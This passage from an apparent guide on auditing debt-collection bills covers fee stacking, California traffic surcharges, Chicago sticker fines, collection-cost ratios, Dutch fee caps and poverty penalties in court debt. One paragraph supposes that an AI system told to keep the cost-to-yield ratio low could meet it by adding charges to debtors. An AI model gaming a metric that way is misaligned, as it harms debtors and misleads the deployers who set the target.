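A long bill isn't suspicious in itself. A garage that lists parts and labour separately is more open than one that asks for a lump sum. In itemised cost recovery, each line charges the debtor once for an expense they caused, at roughly the amount spent. For example, drunk drivers in California can owe the actual cost of the laboratory test, up to $50, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Criminal Fine and Fee System and Notable Related Actions* (2023).

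Calling a charge a "fee" is weak evidence that it reflects an actual cost. The National Consumer Law Center's *Criminal Justice Debt* explains that a court may base a fee on what the service costs or take it from a preset schedule. Chicago's *Vehicle Violation Debt Relief Ordinance of 2025* defines collection costs more strictly, limiting them to "the expenses and time incurred" in collecting a debt.

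A percentage surcharge is harder to classify. If the court's contract gives the agency a commission on everything it recovers, the percentage is what collection costs the court. Otherwise it looks arbitrary, because a letter about $230 costs no more to send than a letter about $100. A system therefore needs the contract to tell whether the surcharge recovers a cost.

### Reading a bill line by line

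An AI system can check for stacking in five steps:

1. List every charge separately. If the ledger has only "court costs, $80", ask for the breakdown and mark the line unclear until it arrives.
2. Note the contract term, statute or ordinance that authorises each charge, which the validity check should already have found.
3. Record the stated purpose of each charge: to punish, to recover a cost or to fund something else.
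4. Identify the base of each charge, which may be a flat sum, a percentage of the principal or a percentage of the running balance. If the base includes earlier add-on charges, recalculate without them and report the difference.
5. Compare the charges with each other, and with those on the debtor's other accounts. Look for two charges that fund the same thing or punish the same lapse.

On the $299 bill, step 4 produces the $39. If the rule reads "30% of the amount due", a lawyer could perhaps defend either base, so the system should show a person both totals instead of quietly using the larger one. Step 5 depends on how the court justifies the late fee. A penalty for lateness has a different purpose from the collection surcharge, but if the fee covers the cost of sending reminders, both charges recover collection costs.

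Fee money can also be spent on something other than its stated purpose. *Sentenced To Debt* (Karp, 2025) describes a lawsuit over the jail in Black Hawk County, Iowa, which charges people $25 for booking and $70 a day for room and board. The plaintiffs allege that the sheriff spent some of the proceeds on a gun range with laser tag equipment and cotton candy machines. A federal judge dismissed the suit, and the plaintiffs have appealed. A debtor's file would not show how the money was spent, so an AI system can usually check only the purpose the authorities give.

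### California's traffic fines

A California driver who runs a stop sign faces a base fine of $35, but added charges bring the bill to $234. The Legislative Analyst's Office published the amounts of these charges, and the California State Auditor's *Penalty Assessment Funds* (2018) lists where the money goes.

| Charge | Amount | Base | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base fine | $35 | Set by offence | Mostly local funds |
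| State penalty | $40 | $10 per $10 of fine | State programmes, such as victim restitution and police training |
| County penalty | $28 | $7 per $10 | County funds |
| Court construction penalty | $20 | $5 per $10 | Courthouses |
| DNA penalties (two) | $4 and $16 | $1 and $4 per $10 | DNA identification |
| Emergency medical penalty | $8 | $2 per $10 | County emergency medical fund |
| State surcharge | $7 | 20% of fine | State general fund |
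| Court operations assessment | $40 | Flat | Trial courts |
| Conviction assessment | $35 | Flat | Courthouses |
| Night court fee | $1 | Flat | Evening and weekend sessions |

Courts round the fine up to the next $10 before they apply the penalties, so the driver pays penalties on $40. The rounding adds $14.50. Under the same rules, a $100 fine becomes $486 even if the driver pays on time.

These figures are still close to current. The Judicial Council of California's *Uniform Bail and Penalty Schedules* (2025) lists a total of $233 for a $35 base fine, excluding the night court fee. The state allows some counties to charge more. In the Yolo County Superior Court's *Vehicle Code — Infractions*, many offences carry a base fine of $45 and a total of $274, so an extra $10 on the base fine adds $41 to the total.

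None of the add-on charges in the $234 is calculated on another. The law sets the state surcharge as a percentage of the base fine. A system that checked only for this kind of stacking would therefore find nothing wrong with this bill.

Two charges on the bill, totalling $55, fund courthouse construction, and two others, totalling $20, fund DNA identification. Splitting a charge in two doesn't raise the driver's total, since a single DNA penalty of $5 per $10 would also come to $20. But it makes it harder to see how much of the bill goes to one programme, and so whether the amount is reasonable. The California State Auditor examined the charges and found that they did not appear to be based on what the programmes needed.

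Drivers who pay late can owe a further charge called a civil assessment. CalMatters (2022) reported that courts could impose it each time a driver missed a deadline, and that it could add up to $300 to tickets that started at $35. California's 2022–23 budget cut the maximum to $100. It also sent the revenue to the general fund instead of a court fund, so the courts no longer benefit directly from each assessment.

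Every traffic ticket in California carries the overlapping charges, so a system that reported them file by file would send its supervisor the same message thousands of times. It should report the fee schedule once, to someone who can question it, and report individual files only when their charges differ from the schedule.

### Chicago's vehicle stickers

Chicago fines drivers $200 for not having the city sticker that residents must buy for their cars. The late penalty used to be another $200, but the city now charges $250 for the ticket and late penalty together. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Chicago Ordinance O2019-5547*, the city still adds a 22% fee if the debt goes to collections. The total is then $305 if the fee applies to the whole $250, or $294 if it applies only to the ticket.

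Repeated tickets could cost drivers much more than late penalties. In Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago drivers could see $70M in refunds over city sticker tickets*, a lawyer who sued the city said one client had received about 35 tickets in a month. If those were all sticker tickets with the old late penalty, the client would have owed about $14,000 for one continuing lapse. The city has since ended same-day and consecutive-day ticketing.

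In February 2026 a Cook County judge ruled that Chicago had overcharged drivers on about a million tickets. The city said it was considering an appeal. The drivers had argued that a $250 limit in Illinois law covers the fine and late penalty together (Fox 32 Chicago, *Cook County judge rules Chicago overcharged residents for parking tickets, other violations*). On that reading, the total is unlawful even if each charge would be lawful alone, so a checker that reviewed each charge separately would have missed the problem.

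Drivers who buy the sticker late also pay a separate $60 late charge. An Illinois appeals court upheld the charge as a penalty and a deterrent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chicago Car Sticker Tax Case Properly Tossed, Appeals Court Says* (2025), so its purpose should be recorded as penalty and deterrence. Under the ruling, someone who forgets to renew can pay $60 for buying late, $200 for driving without the sticker and $50 for paying the ticket late. These charges are legally distinct, but the first two punish much the same lapse, and step 5 should identify that overlap.

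### Fees for making a payment

Some creditors charge people for paying. They may add a flat "convenience fee" for paying by phone or online, a percentage for using a card, or a set-up fee for paying by instalments. Karp reports complaints from activists that people with court debts pay charges for missed payments and then a fee to use a payment plan.

These fees are easy to underestimate because they appear only when the debtor pays. A 3% card fee on the $299 bill is $8.97, and about $6 of that comes from applying the fee to the add-on charges. A flat $4 fee is smaller per payment, but a debtor who pays in twelve instalments pays $48 in fees.

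Card companies charge the businesses that accept cards, so a payment fee can recover a real cost. The system should compare the fee with what the payment processor charges and check whether the debtor has a free alternative that they can actually use. An option to post a cheque, for example, doesn't help someone without a bank account.

A pay-by-phone fee made some sense when it helped cover the cost of having an employee take the card details. A company that replaces its staff with a voice agent and keeps the old fee is probably no longer recovering a cost. The agent should mention the free way to pay before it accepts a payment that carries a fee, whether or not the law requires this (US guidance on such fees has changed).

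### Who voted for the total?

Supporters of court fees argue that people who cause a cost should pay it. Bill Brough, a former California assemblyman, told Karp that taxpayers should not cover the cost of incarceration. Anthony Palumbo, a New York state senator, said there was "nothing predatory" about making convicted people contribute to funds for crime victims and DNA work. Legislators also enacted each charge separately and in public, and it seems odd to object to the total if every charge is lawful.

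The argument that users should pay works fairly well for fees and badly for many surcharges. A driver who runs a stop sign has used the court's time but not a DNA laboratory, and the California State Auditor found that many penalties fund programmes with no direct connection to the offence. Shafroth (2018), in *Criminal Justice Debt in the South*, argues more broadly that courts and law enforcement are core government functions that everyone should fund. A system can check a bill for stacking without adopting this position on public finance.

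The usual reply to the point about separate enactment is that no one voted on the total, but I think this proves less than its supporters suppose. California did add its charges one at a time. The total for a stop-sign ticket was $75 after the state penalty of 1980, $130 after two additions in 2002 and $237 by 2010, and the California State Auditor says the legislature added the charges "in a piecemeal fashion". But nobody votes on a household's total tax bill either, and legislators adding a $4 charge in 2010 could have looked up what drivers already paid.

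The reply is stronger for punishments, because a punishment should fit the offence. California imposes its penalties and surcharges as part of the monetary punishment, so the punishment for running a stop sign is $158, and fees add another $76. The legislature set a $35 fine for the offence, then raised the punishment whenever it needed to fund something else. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends merging most of the charges into a single statewide charge, which would require legislators to choose the total.

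### When every line is a real cost

Suppose a landlord wins a $100 judgment against a former tenant. The landlord has paid $40 to file the case and $60 to have the court papers delivered, and then pays the sheriff $45 to take the money from the tenant's bank account. The law lets the landlord recover all of these costs, so the tenant owes $245. The stacking check should pass this bill because every charge has a receipt and its own purpose, and none is a percentage of another. Whether it was sensible to spend $145 to collect $100 is a separate question about the cost of collection.

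Fees can be stacked even when each one has a receipt. Suppose an agency spends $5 on one letter about a debtor's five debts and adds $5 to each account. Each file contains a real letter and a $5 expense, but the debtor pays $25 for that letter. The system can find the overcharge only by comparing the accounts.

Earlier charges can also lead to real costs. Kendy Garrett, whose case Karp describes, owed an Oklahoma court $1,200 in fines and fees after an arrest in 2009. She paid $835 but still owed $1,199 by her last arrest in 2018, so the court must have added at least $834. Garrett says that every arrest for non-payment brought new charges for the arrest and the jail. Those charges may have matched what the sheriff spent, but the money was spent to collect a balance that already included fees from earlier attempts.

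For any charge that follows a missed payment, the system should therefore work out which part of the debt was unpaid at the time. This may depend on how the court applied earlier payments. If the driver with the $299 bill pays $100 and the court credits it to the fine, any later enforcement collects only add-on charges. If the court credits it to the charges first, the whole fine remains unpaid, and the next penalty will look like a response to the original offence.

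## Collection costs that exceed the principal

The landlord in the last section spent $145 to collect a $100 judgment and passed the whole cost on to the tenant. People say that collection "cost more than the debt" when the charges on the bill exceed the original debt, when the collector spends more than it recovers, or when the debtor loses more than they owed. Each of these three situations needs its own ratio, calculated from different records.

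### Three ratios

Let $P$ be the principal and $A$ the add-on charges, so that $D = P + A$ is the full debt when enforcement begins. The collector spends $C$ and recovers $Y$. The debtor's further loss, $L$, is everything enforcement costs them beyond paying $D$, such as wages from a lost job.

$$\text{add-on ratio} = \frac{A}{P} \qquad \text{cost-to-yield ratio} = \frac{C}{Y} \qquad \text{loss-to-debt ratio} = \frac{L}{D}$$

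Any one of these can be high while the other two are close to zero. In the invented cases below, the debtor starts with an unpaid $200 bill and eventually pays in full.

| What the collector does | Add-on ratio | Cost-to-yield ratio | Loss-to-debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds five late fees of $60 and spends $5 on reminders | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Adds nothing, but pays $300 to trace a debtor who has moved | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
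| Adds nothing and spends $10 to freeze a bank account; the rent payment fails, and losing the flat costs the debtor $3,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 15 |

The collector that paid $300 to trace someone wasted its own money and took nothing extra from the debtor, so a high cost-to-yield ratio is not extraction in itself. The ratio is still worth checking because a creditor can't defend a harsh measure as a way to raise money if the measure loses money.

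Lowering the cost-to-yield ratio can raise the add-on ratio. If the landlord had absorbed his costs, he would have spent $145 to recover $100, a cost-to-yield ratio of 1.45. Because he charged them to the tenant, he recovered $245, which lowered his ratio to 0.59 but raised the tenant's add-on ratio from 0 to 1.45. An AI system told to keep the cost-to-yield ratio low could therefore do so by adding charges. Replacing human callers with software also lowers the ratio, but freezing a debtor's bank account still does as much damage.

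The add-on ratio depends on which amount is treated as the principal, as it did for the Chinese lender's late charges. On the $299 traffic bill, the ratio is 1.99 if the principal is the $100 fine and 0.66 if it is the $180 the driver owed before she missed the deadline. For a Californian who pays the $234 stop-sign ticket on time, the ratio is 5.7 on the base fine and zero on the amount first due. The amount first due is the better choice for this marker, which is meant to measure the cost of paying late. The stacking check already covers charges that were on the ticket from the start.

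### What ten counties spent

*The Steep Costs of Criminal Justice Fees and Fines* (Menendez, Crowley and colleagues, 2019), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, was a first attempt to measure what criminal fines and fees cost to collect relative to the revenue they raise. It covered ten counties in Texas, New Mexico and Florida. The researchers watched more than 1,000 court proceedings in seven of the counties to estimate the cost of the time judges, lawyers and court staff spent on fines and fees. Where they could get the figures, they added the cost of collection staff and of jailing people who had not paid. They then compared the total with one year's revenue.

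| County (thousands of dollars) | Collected | Hearings and collection staff | Jail | Spent per dollar collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Texas | 26,929 | 4,796 | 4,627 | $0.35 |
| El Paso, Texas | 8,132 | 801 | 2,917 | $0.46 |
| Bernalillo, New Mexico | 1,862 | 40 | 2,138 | $1.17 |
| Santa Fe, New Mexico | 724 | 54 | 239 | $0.41 |
| Socorro, New Mexico | 119 | 14 | 81 | $0.80 |

The study's best-known result is that these governments spent 41 cents to collect each dollar, which matches the combined totals for the seven Texas and New Mexico counties (about $15.7 million spent to collect $38.4 million). Travis and El Paso counties collected nine-tenths of that money, so the average is a poor guide to costs in a small county.

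Jail costs account for most of the variation. In Bernalillo County they made up 98% of documented costs, and without them the county would have spent about 2 cents per dollar. In Miami-Dade County, where courts do not jail people for failing to pay, hearings cost about 3 cents per dollar, though Menendez and colleagues had no Florida jail data. A programme can therefore look efficient on average even if one of its enforcement steps loses money.

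An AI system should calculate the ratio of collection cost to principal for the next step in collecting a debt. A magistrate in Socorro County issues a warrant after the first missed payment and a warrant with a bond after the second. The third leads to a charge that carries three days in jail. Menendez and colleagues put the cost of jail at between $55 and $180 per person per day, so those three days cost the public $165 to $540. The court may also credit the days against the debt, which leaves less to collect. A system preparing the paperwork for that charge on a $150 balance should show the magistrate these numbers.

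Menendez and colleagues compare their figure of 41 cents per dollar raised with the Internal Revenue Service, which spends 34 cents to collect every $100, and conclude that fines and fees cost 121 times as much to collect. This is a reasonable argument for funding courts through taxes, but weaker evidence that courts collect badly, because employers withhold much of the income tax and send it in at their own expense. A closer comparison would be the cost of collecting small overdue tax bills. Some of the spending on fines also serves to punish, but that doesn't justify the cost of collecting fees that exist to raise revenue.

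Menendez and colleagues could not price police time spent on warrants, the work of suspending driving licences, or probation officers' time spent on payment reminders. They also left out what debtors and their families lose, so their figures do not measure the loss-to-debt ratio. These omissions make the true costs higher than their estimate. The estimate may overstate the cost of jail, however, because a jail's average daily cost includes buildings and guards that the county pays for even when a bed is empty. Releasing one debtor therefore probably saves less than the average.

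Public bodies also pass costs to each other. A typical speeding ticket in Austin carried $103 in fees, of which $76 went to the state, while the city paid for collection. A ratio calculated from the state's accounts alone would look excellent. A system that can see only the deployer's spending should therefore report its figure as a minimum.

Newer figures are scarce. According to the summary of a related report, the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *If We Only Knew the Cost*, Texas was the only one of the three states that tracked enforcement costs, and it stopped in September 2019. In *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of Criminal Justice Fees*, Solis (2023) instead examines how New Mexico's economy is affected when households pay fees rather than buy things. Solis estimates that $97.3 million in fees over six years cost the state $4.4 million in tax revenue, or less than 5 cents per dollar of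 fees. That estimate excludes the cost of jailing people who don't pay.

### Tyler v. Hennepin County

Geraldine Tyler bought a one-bedroom condominium in Minneapolis in 1999. The property tax went unpaid after she moved to a senior community in 2010, and by 2015 she owed about $2,300 in tax and $13,000 in interest and penalties, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Surplus from home's tax forfeiture sale must be returned to owner*. Hennepin County took the condo, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money, as Minnesota law allowed.

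$$\text{add-on ratio} = \frac{13{,}000}{2{,}300} \approx 5.7 \qquad \text{loss-to-debt ratio} \approx \frac{40{,}000 - 15{,}000}{15{,}000} \approx 1.7$$

The county's cost-to-yield ratio was probably low, since a single foreclosure brought in $40,000. A check on the county's efficiency would have revealed no problem. If only the unpaid tax counts as the debt, Tyler lost $37,700 more than she owed, about 16 times the debt.

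In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the county could sell Tyler's home to recover her tax debt but could not keep more than she owed without compensating her. A federal law of 1798 already followed this principle, letting officials sell only as much of a piece of land as they needed to cover the tax due on it. The county also argued that Tyler had other debts secured on the home, but the Court answered that she could have used the $25,000 surplus to reduce them. A system that estimates a debtor's loss should likewise count home equity even when other creditors have claims on it.

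The ruling limits the loss-to-debt ratio but not the add-on ratio. The Court treated the full $15,000 as the debt, so even if the county had returned the $25,000, Tyler would still have paid $13,000 for being late with $2,300. The limit on losses also depends on the sale price. If the condo had been worth $60,000 but sold for the same price, Tyler would have lost another $20,000 that the county never received and so could not return. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Ruling Strikes Blow to States' Tax Forfeiture Laws* lists the government's duty to seek a good price among the questions the Court left open, and *Pung v. Isabella County* later raised it.

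### The "grossly disproportional" test

Tyler had also argued that the county imposed an excessive fine, which the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The Court did not decide that point, but it had set a test for excessive fines in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). In that case, a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawfully obtained cash without declaring it, and the government sought to keep it all. The Court ruled that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The maximum fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and the failure to report had done the government little harm, so the Court held that taking the whole sum would be unconstitutional.

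*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the same constitutional limit to states and their local governments. Indiana had seized a Land Rover worth about $42,000 from a man who had sold a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the seizure was excessive, and Indiana's courts eventually ordered the state to return the car.

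The U.S. Supreme Court has never set a numerical limit, though it held in *Bajakajian* that a forfeiture 71 times the maximum fine was excessive. It has also left open whether courts must consider what a person can afford, but some state courts do. In *City of Seattle v. Long* (2021), Washington's Supreme Court struck down roughly $550 in towing and storage charges against a man who lived in the towed truck.

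Courts have also not settled which charges count as fines. Interest that only compensates a county for waiting is probably not a punishment, but a late penalty may be. In *Tyler*, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a nonbinding separate opinion, joined only by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, that the limit covers any scheme that serves partly to punish. Under that view, as the Fines and Fees Justice Center summarises it, a scheme that exists only to deter late payment can still be punitive.

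An AI system can't turn this test into a criterion, because the test has no threshold. The test also compares a penalty with an offence, whereas the add-on ratio compares charges with a debt. A system can still compare a penalty with the maximum fine for the underlying offence and give a lawyer the result.

### Legal caps on collection costs

Some countries set numerical limits on collection costs. In the Netherlands, a decree in Staatsblad (2012), the official gazette, limits what a creditor may charge for collection before going to court. The limit is 15% of the first €2,500, 10% of the next €2,500 and 5% of the next €5,000, with lower rates above that. It is never below €40 or above €6,775, before any sales tax. Incasso.nl's *Collection costs*, a collection firm's guide, lists the same amounts for 2026.

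| Debt | Highest collection charge | Add-on ratio |
|---|---|---|
| €25 | €40 | 1.60 |
| €100 | €40 | 0.40 |
| €1,000 | €150 | 0.15 |
| €5,000 | €625 | 0.13 |
| €10,000 | €875 | 0.09 |

The percentage falls as the debt grows because the work of collecting it does not grow in proportion. An earlier decree for public creditors, in Staatsblad (2009), capped costs at 15% for debts of any size, although according to its explanatory note, 15% of a large sum could be far too much. Staatsblad (2017) then gave public bodies the graduated scale. The driver's original traffic bill was $180, and her late fee and collection surcharge came to $119. On a debt of €180, the scale would allow €40.

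The €40 minimum needs a safeguard because a creditor could otherwise charge it for every small instalment. Under Staatsblad's *Besluit kwaliteit incassodienstverlening* (2024), a creditor may charge €40 for the first late instalment in six months and €20 for each later one. The rule covers instalments up to €266.67, where 15% equals €40. Someone who misses six monthly payments of €50 and gets a reminder for each would owe €140 in charges, instead of €240 for six minimum charges. If the creditor sends one reminder for all six, the charge is €40.

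The scale stops applying once a bailiff takes formal steps. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de tarieven van ambtshandelingen van gerechtsdeurwaarders 2026* (2025) sets a separate price for each official act, including one at €125.57. Added to the €40 already charged, that act brings the costs on a €100 debt to about €166. A good time for a system to compare costs with principal is therefore just before a file goes to the bailiff.

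Other countries cap collection costs differently. German law limits the agency costs a debtor must reimburse to what a lawyer could have charged under the statutory fee schedule, with a lower rate for an undisputed debt paid at the first demand. England and Wales set a fixed fee for each stage of enforcement. When that system began in 2014, enforcement agents outside the High Court charged £75 for taking a case and another £235 when it moved to the stage at which agents visit. Those two fees alone would add £310 to a £100 debt, so a cap can make charges predictable and still let them reach several times the principal.

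A charge above a legal cap already fails the validity check. A charge within the cap needs a separate threshold for extraction. A ratio of charges to principal would probably be a poor threshold on its own, because a €40 charge for a letter and some office work may be reasonable even for a debt as small as €25. The threshold should therefore combine a ratio with a minimum amount in euros or dollars.

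Dutch law also allows a simpler check, which is whether the collection firm is on the official register. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie Invoeringstoets Wki* (2026) explains that since 1 October 2026, debtors need not pay an unregistered firm and owe it no collection costs. Lawyers and bailiffs are exempt from registering. In June the register held 269 firms, and the ministry believed that many more should have joined. An AI system can look up the firm's name before it adds a charge.

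Another warning sign is that a debtor can afford to pay only the growing interest and costs, and so never reduces the principal. The Dutch government describes this situation in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Preventie en bestrijding van stille armoede en sociale uitsluiting* (2026). According to the letter, further collection then no longer helps to recover the original debt and may become a business model in its own right. This pattern is easy to find in a ledger. If someone has paid every month for a year and the principal has not fallen, the system should report the file.

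### Is a costly collection worth it as a warning?

A creditor could object that spending $150 to collect $100 can be sensible because of its effect on everyone else. If a city dropped every fine that would cost more to collect than it was worth, people would notice that they could avoid paying a $50 ticket by waiting. Those who had paid promptly would feel cheated and might not do so again. The Dutch letter starts from a similar principle, that people must be able to rely on others to meet their obligations.

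The argument is stronger than it may look. Imagine a city that sends out 1,000 fines of $100. With enforcement, 900 people pay on time, and the city spends $150 on each of the other 100, half of whom then pay. It has spent $15,000 to recover $5,000, a cost-to-yield ratio of 3 for the cases it pursued. But if enforcement also raises the share of people who pay on time by $\Delta$, the city comes out ahead whenever

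$$5{,}000 + \Delta \times 1000 \times 100 > 15{,}000,$$

that is, whenever $\Delta$ is more than 10 percentage points. If only 700 people would have paid without enforcement, it brings in an extra $25,000 and is well worth the money. If 850 would have paid anyway, the city loses $5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that the defence stands or falls on a quantity that no single file contains.

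Even when collecting a debt is worth what it costs, that justifies the collector's spending but not necessarily the debtor's loss. A threat can't make someone without money pay, though it can change the behaviour of people who have the money. The city can also keep its threat credible without using its most expensive measure in every case, for example by pursuing a random sample of small fines or deducting what people owe from their tax refunds. Defending a large late penalty as a deterrent also carries a legal risk, because on Gorsuch's reading that purpose can help to make the penalty a fine, which must then pass the test of gross disproportion.

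The evidence on deterrence is thin. Menendez and colleagues report that the counties that jailed people for non-payment collected a smaller share of what they charged than the Florida counties, which did not jail people for it. But their statewide figures show the opposite pattern, with Florida collecting 36% over seven years, compared with 61% in Texas and 59% in New Mexico over five. The statewide totals include felony cases, in which fines are usually larger, so neither comparison isolates the effect of jail. In the Chinese lender's cleaner experiment, the extra missed payments after AI calls suggest that weak collection affects the same borrower's later behavior. The experiment did not test whether other borrowers heard about the weak collection and stopped paying.

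To test the defence that costly collection warns other people to pay, a deployer would need to know how many people pay on time under different enforcement rules, and whether they know the rules. Researchers could compare bills just above and just below an agency's published minimum for pursuing debts. They could also study a policy that counties drop at different times, using the counties that still have it as a comparison. The data should cover several years, since people learn slowly what a collector will do, and should separate those who can pay from those who can't. If on-time payment among people who can pay doesn't fall after a city stops pursuing $50 fines, the city can no longer defend spending $150 to pursue one as a warning to others.

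## Poverty penalties

Poverty penalties are charges or sanctions that people face because they cannot pay at once and in full. A charge or sanction meets this criterion if someone in the same position, but with enough cash on the day the bill arrived, would have avoided it. It then depends on when the debtor could pay rather than on how the debt arose.

This counterfactual test changes one fact and keeps everything else the same. On the $299 traffic bill, the $80 in court surcharges isn't a poverty penalty, because a driver with cash would have owed it too. The $50 late fee and the $69 collection surcharge might be. The test applies whatever a city calls the charge. If a city halves a $120 parking fine for anyone who pays within two weeks, a driver who can't find $60 in that time pays $60 more, even though the bill has no late fee.

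The test of whether a person with cash would have avoided the charge is too broad on its own. It would also flag mortgage interest, and the late fee a rich driver owes after forgetting to pay a ticket. An AI system therefore also has to check whether the debtor lacked the money and whether the charge is more than the delay cost the creditor.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Poor Pay More* (1963), the sociologist David Caplovitz described how low-income families in New York bought furniture and appliances. Many couldn't get credit from the big stores, so they bought on instalments from local merchants and door-to-door sellers who charged more for similar goods. Part of the higher price presumably covered losses on customers who never finished paying.

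Bannon, Nagrecha and Diller (2010) used the term "poverty penalties" for a similar pattern in the courts. Their report for the Brennan Center, *Criminal Justice Debt: A Barrier to Reentry*, covered the 15 US states with the most prisoners. They read statutes and court rules and spoke to more than 100 court officials, defence lawyers and others. In 14 of the 15 states, they found a law that allowed a poverty penalty or at least one local court that used one. Thirteen states allowed interest or late fees, nine allowed collection fees, and courts in nine charged people for setting up a payment plan. The survey does not show how many people paid these charges or how much they paid.

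### Applying the test

Six common charges and sanctions apply only to debtors who did not pay on the first day. The creditor has costs that could justify some of them but not others.

| Charge or sanction | Example from the 2010 survey | Cost to the creditor that it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | Michigan: 20% after 56 days | Reminders, and doing without the money |
| Instalment fee | $10 in Virginia, $100 in New Orleans | Setting up and tracking the plan |
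| Interest | Allowed in some states on unpaid balances | Doing without the money |
| Collection commission | Alabama: 30% after 90 days | What an agency charges |
| Licence suspension | Used in eight of the 15 states | None |
| Arrest warrant | Used by some courts in all 15 states | None |

Bannon and her co-authors contrast Alabama's 30% collection fee with the state's general limit of 8% interest on private loans. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fee is charged once and the interest limit is annual. Spread over four years, 30% comes to 7.5% a year. But someone who pays on day 91 owes the full 30% for a delay of three months.

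A poverty penalty may be extra time in prison or on probation rather than a charge on the bill. Pennsylvania refused parole to prisoners who had not paid a $60 fee, and some stayed in prison for months because they didn't have the money, which cost the state almost $100 a day. In California, a woman called Michelle owed about $40,000 in restitution after a fraud and drugs case. When her three years of probation ended, the court extended it because she still owed money, and charged her $33 a month for the extra supervision.

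Court records can also hide the reason for a sanction. *Paying the Price* (2024), Maria Rafael's study of New Mexico for the Vera Institute of Justice, reports that courts often summon people who have missed a payment, then issue a warrant for "failure to appear" if they don't come. More than one of the 16 people Vera interviewed had skipped a hearing because they couldn't pay and feared jail. A system that searches only for "failure to pay" would miss these cases, so it should check why the court called the hearing.

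### What states have repealed and kept

States have cut back licence suspension more than any other poverty penalty. By 2024, 24 states and Washington, D.C., had banned it for unpaid court debt, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Policymakers Weigh Pros and Cons of Court Fines and Fees*.

It is less clear how many of the 14 states still charge a poverty penalty. Pew (2026) reports that at least 25 states have repealed some court fees since 2017, but this count includes fees that people owe no matter how quickly they pay. Nevada clearly removed a poverty penalty in 2025, when it abolished fees for payment plans and required courts to allow the plans. Virginia now lets people ask to pay $25 a month, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *2025 Legislative Roundup Part 3* (2025). New Mexico no longer suspends licences over debt or charges $100 for each warrant,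 but its courts can still issue the warrants.

Some places have increased court fees. In Alabama, 39 local acts introduced or raised them between 2012 and 2024, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. Pew warns that slowing tax revenue and property tax cuts could lead other governments to rely on fines and fees again. Nonpayment can still lead to incarceration in 47 states, according to a study cited by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). An AI system therefore needs to check each court's current rules and local fees rather than rely on a state's reputation for reform.

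### Two drivers with the same ticket

Suppose two drivers each receive the $180 traffic bill. One has savings and pays that day. The other takes home $18,000 a year, has no savings, and pays $299 after six months, which is $119 more for the same offence.

She could have paid the $180 in the same six months. A Florida rule that Bannon and colleagues describe presumes that a person can afford a monthly payment of one-twelfth of 2% of annual net income:

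$$\frac{0.02 \times 18{,}000}{12} = 30.$$

Six payments of $30 would have cleared the debt. At 8% interest on the falling balance, the delay would have cost the court $4.20, or about $14 including $10 for administration. If the court does pay the collection agency its $69, that part of the bill reflects a cost, but offering instalments early could have avoided it.

Suppose a third driver has savings, ignores the reminders and also pays $299 after six months. His bill is identical to the low-paid driver's, but poverty didn't cause the increase. A system can't distinguish the two drivers using only the amounts and dates.

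### Refusing to pay and being unable to

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). Danny Bearden owed $750 in fines and restitution as a condition of probation. He borrowed $200 from his parents to make the first payments, then lost his job and couldn't find another. When he didn't pay the rest, a Georgia court revoked his probation and sent him to prison.

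The Supreme Court held that a judge must ask why a person has not paid before sending them to prison. A court may imprison someone who refuses to pay or hasn't made a genuine effort to find the money. If the person has tried and failed, the court must consider alternatives, such as more time, a smaller fine or community service. It may imprison them only if no alternative would adequately serve the state's interest in punishment and deterrence.

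Courts have done a poor job of distinguishing debtors who can't pay from those who won't. A public defender in Illinois told Bannon and colleagues about a judge who asked debtors whether they smoked, and jailed those who did if they had paid nothing since the last hearing. In Michigan, a judge treated a man's cable television as proof that he could pay. An AI system trained on such rulings could learn the same shortcuts and apply them to far more people than one judge sees.

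To draw the distinction properly, a system would need to know:

- what the debtor earns, and how regularly
- what goes on rent, food, children and other debts
- what cash or property the debtor could use without losing a home or job
- whether the notices arrived
- what the debtor has done to find work, borrow or ask for more time.

A collection file usually has the payment history and perhaps some returned mail, but little other evidence of whether the debtor can pay. Debtors can also overstate their ability to pay. Several people told Vera's interviewers that they had promised a judge they would pay, knowing they couldn't, because they feared being arrested on the spot. A promise to pay is therefore weak evidence of ability to pay, although a voice agent may record it as a success.

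An easier method is to presume that certain people can't pay until someone shows otherwise. Bannon and colleagues recommend this for people who receive public benefits or whose income falls below a fixed multiple of the poverty line. The presumption will excuse a few people who could have paid, but two reviewers can check it and get the same answer. For everyone else, the system should record "able", "unable" or "unknown", and never treat "unknown" as a refusal to pay.

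If the next step is a warrant or jail, the system should look for a judge's finding that the person was able to pay. Bloomberg Law's *Unaffordable Court Fines and Fees* describes Brown, a South Carolina woman and a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Lexington County, who fell behind on traffic fines after her son went into hospital and her employer's cheques bounced. She spent 57 days in jail because she couldn't pay $1,900 at once, and she lost her job. According to the article, no court had asked whether she had the money. A missing finding is easy to detect and would have been a reason to stop before the arrest.

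A lawful sanction can still be a poverty penalty, because *Bearden* protects people from prison but not necessarily from milder sanctions. In *Fowler v. Benson* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed Michigan to keep suspending licences for unpaid court debt without first asking whether drivers could pay.

### The Oklahoma County experiment

The effects of these penalties on people are hard to measure because those who can't pay court debts often have other troubles that lead to arrest or unemployment. *Criminalizing Poverty* (Pager, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment in Oklahoma County.

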